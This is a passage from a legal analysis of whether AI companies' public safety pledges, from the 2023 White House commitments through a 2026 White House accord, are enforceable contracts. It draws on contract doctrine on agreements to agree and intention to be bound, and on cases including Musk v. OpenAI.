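# Do AI developers' pledges to agree safety standards later have legal force?

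## What AI developers have pledged, and what they left to be settled later

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have several times signed joint public pledges about safety. Governments have usually arranged the signing. A pledge is any public safety commitment by one or more AI developers, whatever its legal status. The companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and let outsiders audit them. In one pledge they also promised not to build or release a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. They have mostly left for later the standard itself, which would say how much risk is too much, what an auditor has to check and which safeguards are good enough.

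Courts have seen this sort of promise in ordinary business disputes, where people sign a lease at a rent "to be agreed", or a supply contract with the price to be set next year, and then can't agree. Courts usually refuse to enforce an agreement to agree, which is a promise to settle an essential term later with no agreed method for setting it if the parties fail to. They sometimes enforce a promise to negotiate in good faith, and they often enforce a complete bargain that the parties have yet to put into a formal document.

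Whether an AI pledge has legal force therefore depends heavily on the wording of each clause. The labels "voluntary" and "binding" are too coarse, because a single document can contain both a clause that a company could plainly break on a given date and a clause so loose that nobody could ever show a breach.

### What a court needs before it enforces a promise

Courts in common-law countries (England and most countries that took their law from it, including the United States) look for four things before enforcing an ordinary promise as a contract.

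A contract requires an agreement, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. A promise must therefore be made to someone. A company that announces its good intentions to the world has not obviously made an agreement with anyone.

A contract requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. A promise to make a gift does not meet this requirement. Two companies' promises can meet it if each company makes its promise in return for the other's.

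The parties must have intended to be bound. Judges assess this by asking what a reasonable observer would take the words to mean, rather than what the parties privately intended. English judges presume that businesses intend their agreements with each other to have legal effect, then look for signs to the contrary. American judges do not require proof that the parties thought about legal effect, but they generally respect a clear statement that a promise is to have none.

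Finally, the terms must be certain enough. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the American Law Institute's summary of American law, which judges often follow, the terms must give a court a basis for deciding whether someone broke the promise and for choosing a remedy. An open term, a point that a promise leaves to be settled later, makes the promise unenforceable only if the court cannot tell without it what the parties had to do.

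The remedy is normally money, and there are two main ways to measure it. Suppose a developer agrees to pay a testing firm $700,000 to evaluate its next model. The firm spends $200,000 on staff and equipment, the full cost of the job, and the developer then backs out without paying. Expectation damages put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the promise had been kept. The firm would have been $500,000 ahead and is now $200,000 down, so it gets $700,000. Reliance damages restore only what the injured party spent because it trusted the promise, so the firm gets $200,000.

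If the contract had left the fee "to be agreed", a judge could only guess at the first sum, though the firm could still prove the second from its receipts. The problem is worse for safety pledges, because they usually leave open a level of risk rather than a price, and a judge has no market rate to consult.

### July 2023: a list of practices

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) joined that September. Most of the document's eight commitments describe things to do now. The companies committed to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). They also committed to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model,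 against hackers and disloyal staff, and to publish what their models can and cannot do.

None of these pledges depends on a later agreement. But the companies did not specify how much testing or what level of security they require, so a firm that tests only a little still complies.

One commitment, listed under information sharing, is an early and rather mild case of deferral to joint agreement. The companies undertook to set up or join a forum where they could develop and adopt shared safety standards for the most advanced models. Setting up or joining a forum is a definite act, but adopting a shared standard there depends on the other members agreeing.

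The 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than those already on the market, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. This end date is equally consistent with a serious undertaking and with a stopgap that nobody expected to litigate, so by itself it does little to settle whether the commitments have legal force.

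### May 2024: each company is to draw its own line

The British and South Korean governments announced the next pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (or Seoul Commitments), at an international summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

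AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI governance documents, gives the full wording. The strongest verb in the text is in the opening paragraph, where the companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The same sentence, however, describes everything that follows as "voluntary commitments". A safety framework is a developer's published document stating its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or stopping.

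A second paragraph repeats the 2023 list almost item by item as "current best practices". It omits the forum for shared standards and keeps only a promise "to work toward information sharing", which has no deadline.

Eight numbered paragraphs follow, and the pledge depends mainly on two of them. Under paragraph II, each company is to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The sentence leaves out who decides this. The law firm Freshfields took the obvious reading in its note for clients, which said that each company's framework would outline the risks that the company itself deems intolerable. Home governments only advise. The thresholds "should" take account of input from trusted actors, including those governments "as appropriate", so a company that listens to a government and then ignores its advice has arguably done what the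 paragraph calls for.

In Paragraph IV, each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot apply safeguards that keep the risks below its thresholds. The wording is firm, but the commitment depends on the company's judgment at every step. The company chooses the threshold and assesses whether the remaining risk stays below it, since the text allows further development "only if they assess" that it does. Presumably the company also decides when safeguards "cannot be applied".

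The signatories also stated that, because the science is changing, their approaches under all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future". One of those paragraphs covers the thresholds, so a company whose new model exceeds its own threshold may change the threshold. It must then announce the change and give its reasons.

However, the definitions at the end do say, though again only with the word "should", that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." If every company had followed this, each framework would contain something an outsider could check, which is most of what the certainty requirement is about.

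In the Seoul Commitments, the companies agreed that each would write a safety standard, but they did not agree on any standard. Two people who welcomed the commitments in statements collected by the UK government described them differently. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, accurately described many parties "agreeing to set out such red lines". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, was inaccurate in saying the commitments established that the major companies "agree on basic safety standards".

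At the Seoul summit, governments agreed in a separate statement to develop common risk thresholds for advanced AI, according to the UK government's closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies were not parties to that promise and said only that their own thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments belong.

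### September 2026: four layers and a promise to meet

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI of every kind.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. President Trump signed too. The accord, which also carries the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has one page of terms and one page of signatures.

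Its core is a set of four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they are also meant to ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
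3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that problems get fixed.

Accounts of the text differ on whether companies must build these layers. Mascellino writes that they "should" establish them. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the companies as "required" to implement controls, but that is the reporter's word, not a quotation from the document. "Should" expresses a recommendation, and a lawyer for one of the companies would rely on it. The other side would point to the closing lines, which webindia123 quotes directly, where the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not any law requires it.

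The layers set out who monitors whom, but include almost no standards for what the monitors should accept. To settle those, the companies agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. This is the clause that most resembles an agreement to agree. Published accounts of it mention no deadline, voting rule, arbiter or fallback if the six companies cannot agree.

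The Accord also suggests, without promising anything, that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually. This is useful evidence on intention, because people who think a rule might one day deserve legal force seem to believe it has none today.

Most commentary on the Accord when it was signed suggested that it was not legally binding. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and told reporters it was "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Amodei stressed that it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the framework a positive step in many ways, and Londono, writing for Cato, described a voluntary document on the way to a standard of self-regulation (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier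 AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Wheeler, a critic at the Brookings Institution, objected that it leaves the developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). These remarks do not change the text, but a court asking how a reasonable observer understood the Accord at the time would find them hard to ignore, especially Trump's, because he signed it.

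### The deadlines of 3 December 2026

The Accord set no dates for its four layers. The companies supplied some on 3 December 2026, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House then published each company's commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The December list names SpaceX where the September reports name xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

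Dates make the pledges more certain, because on 1 January 2027 anyone with access to the facts can establish whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the dates mostly apply to the easy steps. A company can hire an auditor on time and give it a narrow brief, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The roadmap is itself a plan to be filled in later. The January standards are "internal", and the White House listed them among the things that each company has undertaken, so the natural reading is that each will write its own. If so, the Accord sets no deadline for the only joint task it leaves unfinished, which is formulating standards together.

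The new dates did not make the pledge binding either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as describing "official deadlines" for the goals of a "nonbinding accord".

### A proposal for agreed limits

Three days before that meeting, on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made the more ambitious proposal that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would move over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

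Legally, this is an invitation to make an agreement. If every rival accepted it in its present form, the labs would have a possible measure, but no number set on it and no test for whether a safeguard is adequate. Still, naming a possible measure gives negotiators, or conceivably a judge, something to start from, and the Accord names none for its future standards.

### Sorting the clauses

The clauses of the three signed pledges fall into four types. The first type sets present duties, which a company can meet or fail to meet without any further decision about what they mean. The second leaves terms for each company to fill in alone, the third leaves terms for the signatories to settle together, and the fourth only expresses hopes.

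| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul Commitments, 2024 | The Accord and its deadlines, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A present duty** | Red-team new models; publish their abilities and limits; set up or join a forum on standards | Publish a safety framework before the summit in France; give public reasons for any change of approach | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 |
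| **A term each company fills alone** | How much testing; how much security | The thresholds; the safeguards; whether the remaining risk is low enough | What the internal controls consist of; what the auditor examines; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| **A term the signatories are to settle together** | The shared standards that the forum is to develop | None among the companies | Updated safety standards and best practices, at regular meetings |
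| **A hope** | Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Much the same, for "the world's greatest challenges" | Hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 (an "aim"); perhaps codify the steps in law |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model is worded as a present duty, but it is not in the first row because it has no content until a company has chosen its thresholds. "Aim to hold a meeting" could move up a little, since a company that never tried to convene its committee would have broken even that pledge.

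The difference between the second and third rows matters most. Seoul mostly leaves the standards to each company. The Accord does some of that too, as Wheeler complains, but it relies on joint agreement for the common standards that would give its four layers some practical effect. The law treats these two approaches differently, even though they look alike to a lay reader because the standard is missing in both.

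If one party can settle a term left open however it likes, it may have promised nothing. Lawyers call this an illusory promise, because its words leave the speaker free to do nothing. "We will stop if we decide that we should" is close to a pure example. But that party also needs nobody else's consent to settle the term. Once a company publishes a threshold, its conduct can be compared with a definite text, at least until the company revises it. And a company that pledged to publish a framework but published none would have failed to do something specific.

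Where the six signatories must agree on the missing standard together, any one of them can block it by withholding consent, so they can fail to set a standard even if all six are sincere. A judge asked to supply the standard would have to invent one, and judges are reluctant to make agreements for parties who did not make their own. A narrower duty to take part in negotiations honestly has a better chance of being enforced, but courts in different jurisdictions disagree about whether such a duty exists.

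### What to ask of any pledge, and in what order

The order matters, because some answers make later questions unnecessary and others do not.

1. What do the words commit someone to do, by when, and who is that someone? "Will", "should" and "aim to" are three different strengths of promise. A chief executive's signature may or may not commit the company that trains the models.
2. Is it a contract at all? That means asking who received the promise, what they gave for it, and whether an observer would have thought that the parties meant it to have legal effect. If the answer is no, go straight to question 5.
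3. If a term is open, what sort of gap is it? One company may be free to fill it, or several may have to agree, or the parties may have settled everything and lack only the formal document.
4. Has anyone filled the gap since? Safety frameworks, meeting records and later announcements can supply a term that was missing on the day of signing.
5. Does some other law reach the pledge? A public statement that misleads customers or investors can create liability with no contract anywhere in sight, and some statutes now require developers to publish safety frameworks. This question stays open even if the pledge failed at question 2.
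6. If no law reaches it, what would the signatories have had to write instead?

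## Is the pledge a contract at all?

The pledge's vagueness matters only if the pledge otherwise qualifies as a contract. A claimant would first have to show that the companies intended it to be legally binding and that whoever received it gave something in return.

### Did the companies mean to be bound?

Judges look at outward behaviour to decide whether someone has agreed to a contract. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife would sell their farm for $50,000, and later insisted he had been joking over drinks. The court made them sell because the buyer had reasonably taken the offer seriously. By the same test, an AI company could not escape a pledge by proving that its chief executive privately thought the signing was just for show.

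English courts presume that business promises are meant to have legal effect, but they don't presume this of family promises, such as a husband's promise of an allowance to his wife (*Balfour v Balfour*, 1919). Businesses find this presumption hard to rebut. In *Edwards v Skyways* (1964), an airline promised an "ex gratia" payment to a pilot it was laying off, then refused to pay. The judge enforced the promise because "ex gratia" meant only that the airline had owed him nothing beforehand.

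A claimant could make the same argument about "voluntary". The word may mean only that no law forced the companies to sign, which is true of nearly every contract. It need not mean that they are free to abandon the pledge later.

But a pledge announced at a summit is more like the collective agreement in *Ford Motor Co v Amalgamated Union of Engineering and Foundry Workers* (1969) than an ordinary business deal. Ford tried to hold trade unions to that written agreement. Although it was commercially important, the judge found no intention to create legal relations, because much of the wording was aspirational and informed opinion at the time held that such agreements had no legal force. Opinion about the Accord leans the same way, and Basu reported that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

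The precedent for Trump's phrase "morally binding" is also unhelpful to a claimant. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), three paper firms had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement and that they "honourably" pledged themselves to it. The House of Lords held that the arrangement was not legally binding. Trump's phrase carries less weight than that clause, which was in the document and expressly kept the courts out, because he was only describing the Accord aloud. It still suggests to an ordinary listener that the obligation is moral and not legal.

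The signatures and the word "committed" are evidence that the pledge is a contract. A signature proves that someone agreed to a text, but not that they meant to be legally bound, since people also sign petitions. "Committed" is stronger evidence, though it can describe either a promise or a present attitude. The English Court of Appeal drew that distinction in *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining* (1989). A parent company had told a bank that its "policy" was to keep a subsidiary able to pay its debts. The subsidiary failed, and the bank lost its case because the parent had truthfully stated its policy at the time but had not promised to keep it.

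A judge would probably find no intention to be bound in the Seoul Commitments, which the companies labelled voluntary. The Accord uses the word "committed", which gives a claimant a slightly better case, but still a weak one.

### Who received the promise, and what did they give for it?

The government is the obvious candidate for the other party to the Accord. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026) quotes Trump, via the Guardian, as saying "I signed it as president." But the published accounts mention no promise by the United States in return. A claimant might suggest that the government's consideration was holding off regulation. That can count if the parties bargained for it, but the signatories wrote that laws might follow, so they had plainly not bargained for an exemption. American courts are also very reluctant to find that the government has contracted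 away its power to legislate, and look for unmistakable words to that effect.

Another difficulty is that a contract with the United States requires an official with actual authority to make it, and apparent authority is not enough. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government agency's local committee told Idaho farmers that their reseeded wheat qualified for federal insurance, although regulations excluded it. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his powers.

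Although a president outranks a crop committee, Congress controls federal spending, and contracting officers with written authority normally make federal contracts. Whether a president could personally accept a company's promise that costs the Treasury nothing is less clear. A court may never need to decide this for the Accord, because a valid presidential signature would not supply the missing consideration.

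The pledge is more likely to be a contract with the other signatories. Rivals can make a contract by exchanging promises, even if they never deal with one another directly. The best authority is *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), in which each owner entering a yacht regatta had written to the club's secretary undertaking to obey the club's rules. One rule made anyone who broke the rules liable for all damage. The *Satanita* broke a rule and sank Lord Dunraven's *Valkyrie*. The House of Lords held that the two owners had a contract with each other, although each had written only to the club.

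The six companies that signed one document at the White House are a little like yacht owners entering a race, and each would like its competitors to accept the same restraints, but the document's wording does not support the comparison very well. In a passage quoted by webindia123, the signatories say that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which reads like six parallel promises, with none given in return for the others. The agreement to meet regularly fits the comparison better, since no company can hold a joint meeting alone, but it is also the clause that gives a court the least to enforce.

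The other party could still be the public, because a company can make an offer to the whole world. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), the company had advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball, an inhaling device, three times a day for two weeks. The advertisement said that the company had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. Louisa Carlill used the ball as directed and caught influenza, and the Court of Appeal awarded her the £100. She had accepted the offer by doing what the advertisement asked, without having to tell the company first, and the trouble of using the ball was consideration. The deposit helped persuade the judges that the company meant the offer seriously.

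The safety pledges are addressed to the whole world, as the Carbolic Smoke Ball advertisement was, but no member of the public has to do anything in return for an audit or a safety framework. A bug bounty, in which a developer offers money to anyone who reports a security flaw, is much closer to that advertisement. If a developer offered $1 million to the first person to prove that it had released a model above its own published threshold, the person who did so would have a respectable claim to the money.

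### A rival, a customer and a member of the public

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, people who gave nothing for a promise can sometimes enforce it because they relied on it. Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* says a promise can bind if the person making it should reasonably have expected others to act on it, if someone did so, and if only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy, often to reliance damages. Many American courts also require the promise to be clear.

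Suppose one signatory of the Accord delays a model for three months to wait for its auditor's report and loses $40 million in sales. Another signatory releases a competing model without an auditor. If the yacht-race argument succeeds and the two have a contract, the first lab must still calculate its loss from the breach. It would have delayed even if its rival had complied, so its expectation damages cover only the sales it lost because the rival's model came out early.

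Under section 90, the lab could ask for the whole $40 million it lost by trusting its rival. To recover that sum, it would have to prove that it would otherwise have released on time. The rival's lawyers would reply that the lab waited because of its own pledge or its own safety policy, and that a sophisticated company could not reasonably risk $40 million on a document that everyone called voluntary.

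The lab would have a weaker case in England, where promissory estoppel can stop someone from going back on a promise not to use existing legal rights but generally cannot create a new right to sue. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a divorced woman failed to recover the allowance her former husband had promised because she had given nothing in return. The Court of Appeal applied the same limit in *Baird Textile Holdings v Marks & Spencer* (2001), where a clothing supplier lost its main customer almost overnight after about thirty years of doing business together.

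Suppose a hospital group pays $2 million for a year's use of a model after reading that the developer will hire an external auditor by 31 December, and the developer hires nobody. The hospital group did not sign the Accord, so it could sue under it only as a third-party beneficiary, someone the parties to a contract intended to benefit and to let sue. American law distinguishes intended beneficiaries from people who merely happen to benefit. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a third party sue if the contract allows it. The Act also lets a third party sue if a term is meant to benefit a class that includes them, unless the parties did not intend that class to be able to enforce the term.

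The hospital could cite the signatories' declaration, reported by webindia123, that the four layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology. Customers are a recognisable class, although confidence is an odd benefit to sue over. The larger problem is that a beneficiary's rights depend on a contract between other parties, so if the six companies made no contract, the hospital has no rights as a beneficiary.

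The hospital's reliance claim is stronger than the rival's, because the hospital paid money and can say why. But its licence probably includes a clause making the written terms the whole agreement, which the developer would cite against any promise made elsewhere. A hospital could avoid this problem by having the audit written into the licence before paying. Whether the announcement misled the hospital is a separate question of consumer and commercial law.

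Someone who is injured by an unaudited model, but never bought it or read the Accord, has the weakest contract claim. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants. It allegedly failed to provide enough pressure during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. New York's highest court refused to let the warehouse's owner sue on the city's contract, because the city had not bargained for the company to owe damages to every resident. The injured person's claim is weaker than the warehouse owner's because the Accord, unlike the city's fairly precise agreement, is not a real contract, was not paid for and is imprecise.

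### Musk v. OpenAI

An American court has considered one developer's founding promises. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its early years. In August 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court. He claimed that they had taken his money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly, then used the money to build a business.

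Musk had no signed contract with OpenAI. At a hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said it was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 she declined to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She called it "debatable" whether Musk's emails and social media posts amounted to a contract or a charitable trust (quoted in Firstpost), and described the merits as a "toss-up" (Courthouse News).

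Two months later, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, rejected the idea that emails sent between 2015 and 2019 formed an express contract, meaning one stated in words. But she let Musk argue that the parties' conduct showed an implied one. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

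| Claim against OpenAI | What Musk alleged | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Express contract** | The founders' emails contained the deal | Failed in May 2025 |
| **Implied contract** | The founders' conduct showed a deal | Survived in May 2025; Musk gave it up that October |
| **Unjust enrichment** | OpenAI unfairly kept the benefit of his money | Went to trial; failed as too late |
| **Breach of charitable trust** | He gave the money for a specific charitable purpose | Went to trial; failed as too late |
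| **Fraud** | The founders gave assurances that they did not mean | Survived in January 2026; not among the claims at trial |

The judge told Musk to choose between overlapping claims, and he dropped his implied contract claim in favor of unjust enrichment. As a result, no court decided whether the founders' assurances were a contract.

The trust claim went further, and in January 2026 the judge sent it to trial. A charitable trust exists when someone hands over property and shows that they intend the recipient to use it for a charitable purpose. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* sets out the judge's reasons. She held that a donor can sue to enforce such a trust, even after giving through intermediaries, as Musk had. A purpose as broad as supporting medical research can be specific enough. Whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts was a disputed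 fact. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that the money came without conditions (Michigan Public, 2026).

The same order shows that private thoughts are relevant to fraud, unlike contract, because California law treats a promise as a false statement of fact if the speaker never intended to keep it. Brockman had written in his notes in November 2017 that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", referring to a type of for-profit company. The judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive. By the trial, however, Musk was pursuing only unjust enrichment and breach of trust claims against OpenAI, according to Good Morning America (2026).

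The trial ended on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it (Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The related claim against Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, also failed. The law academics Murray and Andhov (2026) point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission. Musk then said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge had already suggested that he would struggle, because when he should have known enough to sue was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

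Musk's case slightly helps anyone trying to enforce a safety pledge, because it shows that informal assurances from AI executives can be serious enough to get a claimant to trial. But Musk had given tens of millions of dollars and could point to assurances made to him personally. A company receives no donation for signing a pledge, which rules out the trust claim that got Musk furthest.

The judge dismissed Musk's false advertising claim partly because Musk had helped to write the public statement he said he had relied on. A signatory lab that helped to draft the Accord could meet a similar objection. Claimants who delay may also run out of time. The limit was three years for the trust claim and two for a claim based on an unwritten agreement, and a developer can abandon a pledge so gradually that nobody notices when the time starts to run.

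### Testing agreements with government institutes

Some AI developers have also signed individual agreements with government bodies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these agreements, the institute was to get access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

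These documents look more like contracts than the joint pledges do. Each has a named recipient and a plausible exchange, since the company gets expert testing and the government gets an early look at the model. The main task is also concrete, so a judge can check whether a company gave the institute access before the release date and need not decide how much risk is tolerable. This isn't conclusive, because NIST called each document a memorandum of understanding, a title parties often choose when they want to avoid legal obligations.

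A cooperative research and development agreement would be firmer. Federal law authorises government laboratories to make these agreements with companies, which deals with the problem of authority. The agreements normally cover confidentiality and ownership of results, and courts have enforced them. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had broken one by disclosing a company's confidential information. NIST used these agreements for members of the consortium it set up to support the AI Safety Institute.

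An executive order of 2 June 2026 created another opening for such agreements by telling federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order rules out reading this as a licensing requirement, but leaves agencies room to offer incentives. A developer can stay out without breaking a promise, but if it signs an access agreement in return for a definite benefit, such as a commitment on how the government will handle the developer's secrets, that agreement would be much closer to a contract.

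OpenAI and Microsoft have signed both binding and nonbinding documents with each other. The January 2026 order in Musk's case describes their 2019 deal, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion, agreed to build a supercomputer and received a one-year exclusive licence to sell one model. The OpenAI entities also stated in writing that they had legal authority to sign. In September 2025, by contrast, the two companies signed a nonbinding memorandum of understanding about OpenAI's restructuring. Because both companies are experienced at writing contracts, they and anyone suing them would have trouble persuading a judge that they had made one by accident.

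## When a promise to agree the terms later fails, and what can save it

Suppose a claimant overcomes those objections and persuades a judge that six AI developers meant to bind themselves, each in return for the others' promises. The developers' lawyers will still argue that there is nothing to enforce, because the developers left the safety standards to be agreed later and never agreed them. Whether that defence works depends on what other terms the developers wrote and on whether anybody else could set the standards.

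### The rule and the reason for it

After the First World War, the British government had many surplus tents. In 1921 its disposals authority agreed to sell a firm of general contractors all the old "tentage" that became available, and the firm put down a £1,000 deposit. Under clause 3, the prices and payment dates "shall be agreed upon from time to time". Clause 4 left the delivery periods to be agreed as well, and clause 10 sent all disputes arising out of the agreement to arbitration. In 1922 the two sides failed to agree on prices, and the authority said it no longer considered itself bound. The firm sued for compensation and for an order to stop the authority selling the tents to anyone else.

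The firm lost at every level, ending in the House of Lords with *May & Butcher Ltd v The King (Note)* (1934), which was decided in 1929 but is cited by the date of its law report. The firm had argued that when the parties to a sale have not fixed a price, the buyer pays a reasonable one, as the Sale of Goods Act 1893 provided. Viscount Dunedin replied that this rule was for contracts that did not mention price. These parties had written that they would agree the price between themselves, so a judge who set one would be contradicting them. The arbitration clause did not help the firm either, because the trial judge had held that it did not cover disagreements about what the price should be.

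The leading American case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen, Inc. v. Schumacher* (1981). A shop tenant had a five-year lease, with rent rising from $500 to $650 a month, and could renew for another five years "at annual rentals to be agreed upon". When the tenant gave notice to renew, the landlord asked for $900. The tenant hired an appraiser, who put the market rent at $545.41, and asked the courts to order a renewal at that or another reasonable rent. An intermediate court would have let the trial judge set the rent, but the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, refused to allow it.

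Judge Fuchsberg reasoned that freedom to make contracts is worth nothing without freedom not to make them. A court that chose the rent would be imposing its own view of what the landlord and tenant should have agreed. He would have accepted a formula or an outside yardstick, such as the Consumer Price Index, in place of a figure in the lease. But neither party had accepted any formula, the market rent or a judge's decision. Judge Jasen, dissenting in part, would have let the court fix a reasonable rent so that the tenant did not forfeit the renewal.

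The court refused to impose the market rent, although an appraiser had worked it out to the cent, because the landlord had never agreed to accept it. Someone trying to enforce a safety pledge therefore has to prove both that a usable safety standard exists and that the signatories agreed to be judged by it if their own talks failed.

American states don't all follow New York. In a footnote, the New York Court of Appeals listed contrary decisions from several states, including California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia have their headquarters. But those decisions concerned lease renewals, and a California judge may be much less willing to choose a tolerable level of danger than to look up a market rent.

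Under this rule, a promise that expressly leaves a term to be agreed can be harder to enforce than one that omits the term. In the New York case *Subcarrier Communications, Inc. v Satra Realty, LLC*, a lease set a rent of $1,200 a year and gave the tenant two options to renew, but did not mention the rent after renewal. The judges remarked that they would have held the renewal clause void if it had left the rent to be agreed, but they treated silence differently. Similarly, a judge would have room to require a reasonable audit if a developer promised "an external audit" without mentioning its scope, but not if six developers promised an audit "to standards that we will agree", because they would have kept that decision for themselves.

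### What has saved other open terms

Courts dislike using this rule to let a business out of a deal that both sides plainly thought they had made, and they have found several ways to avoid applying it.

**A standard in the text or the trade.** In May 1930 Arcos, the Soviet government's trading company in Britain, agreed to sell timber "of fair specification" to Hillas, a merchant in Hull. The contract gave Hillas an option to buy much more in 1931, but before Hillas could use it, Arcos sold its whole 1931 output to another buyer. At the hearing on damages, Arcos argued for the first time that the option had never been a contract, because it did not identify the kinds, sizes and qualities of wood and left essential terms to be agreed later.

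In *Hillas & Company Ltd v Arcos Ltd* (1932), the House of Lords rejected that argument and restored an award of £30,000. The judges could use the timber trade to give meaning to "fair specification", since both companies knew what a season's timber looked like. The option also set the price at 5 per cent below the official price list in force during 1931, according to the headnote at i-law, a database of law reports. Lord Wright thought the document badly drafted but told courts not to be too clever at finding faults in a businessman's contract. He distinguished the tent case because Hillas and Arcos had not left prices, times or quantities "to be agreed".

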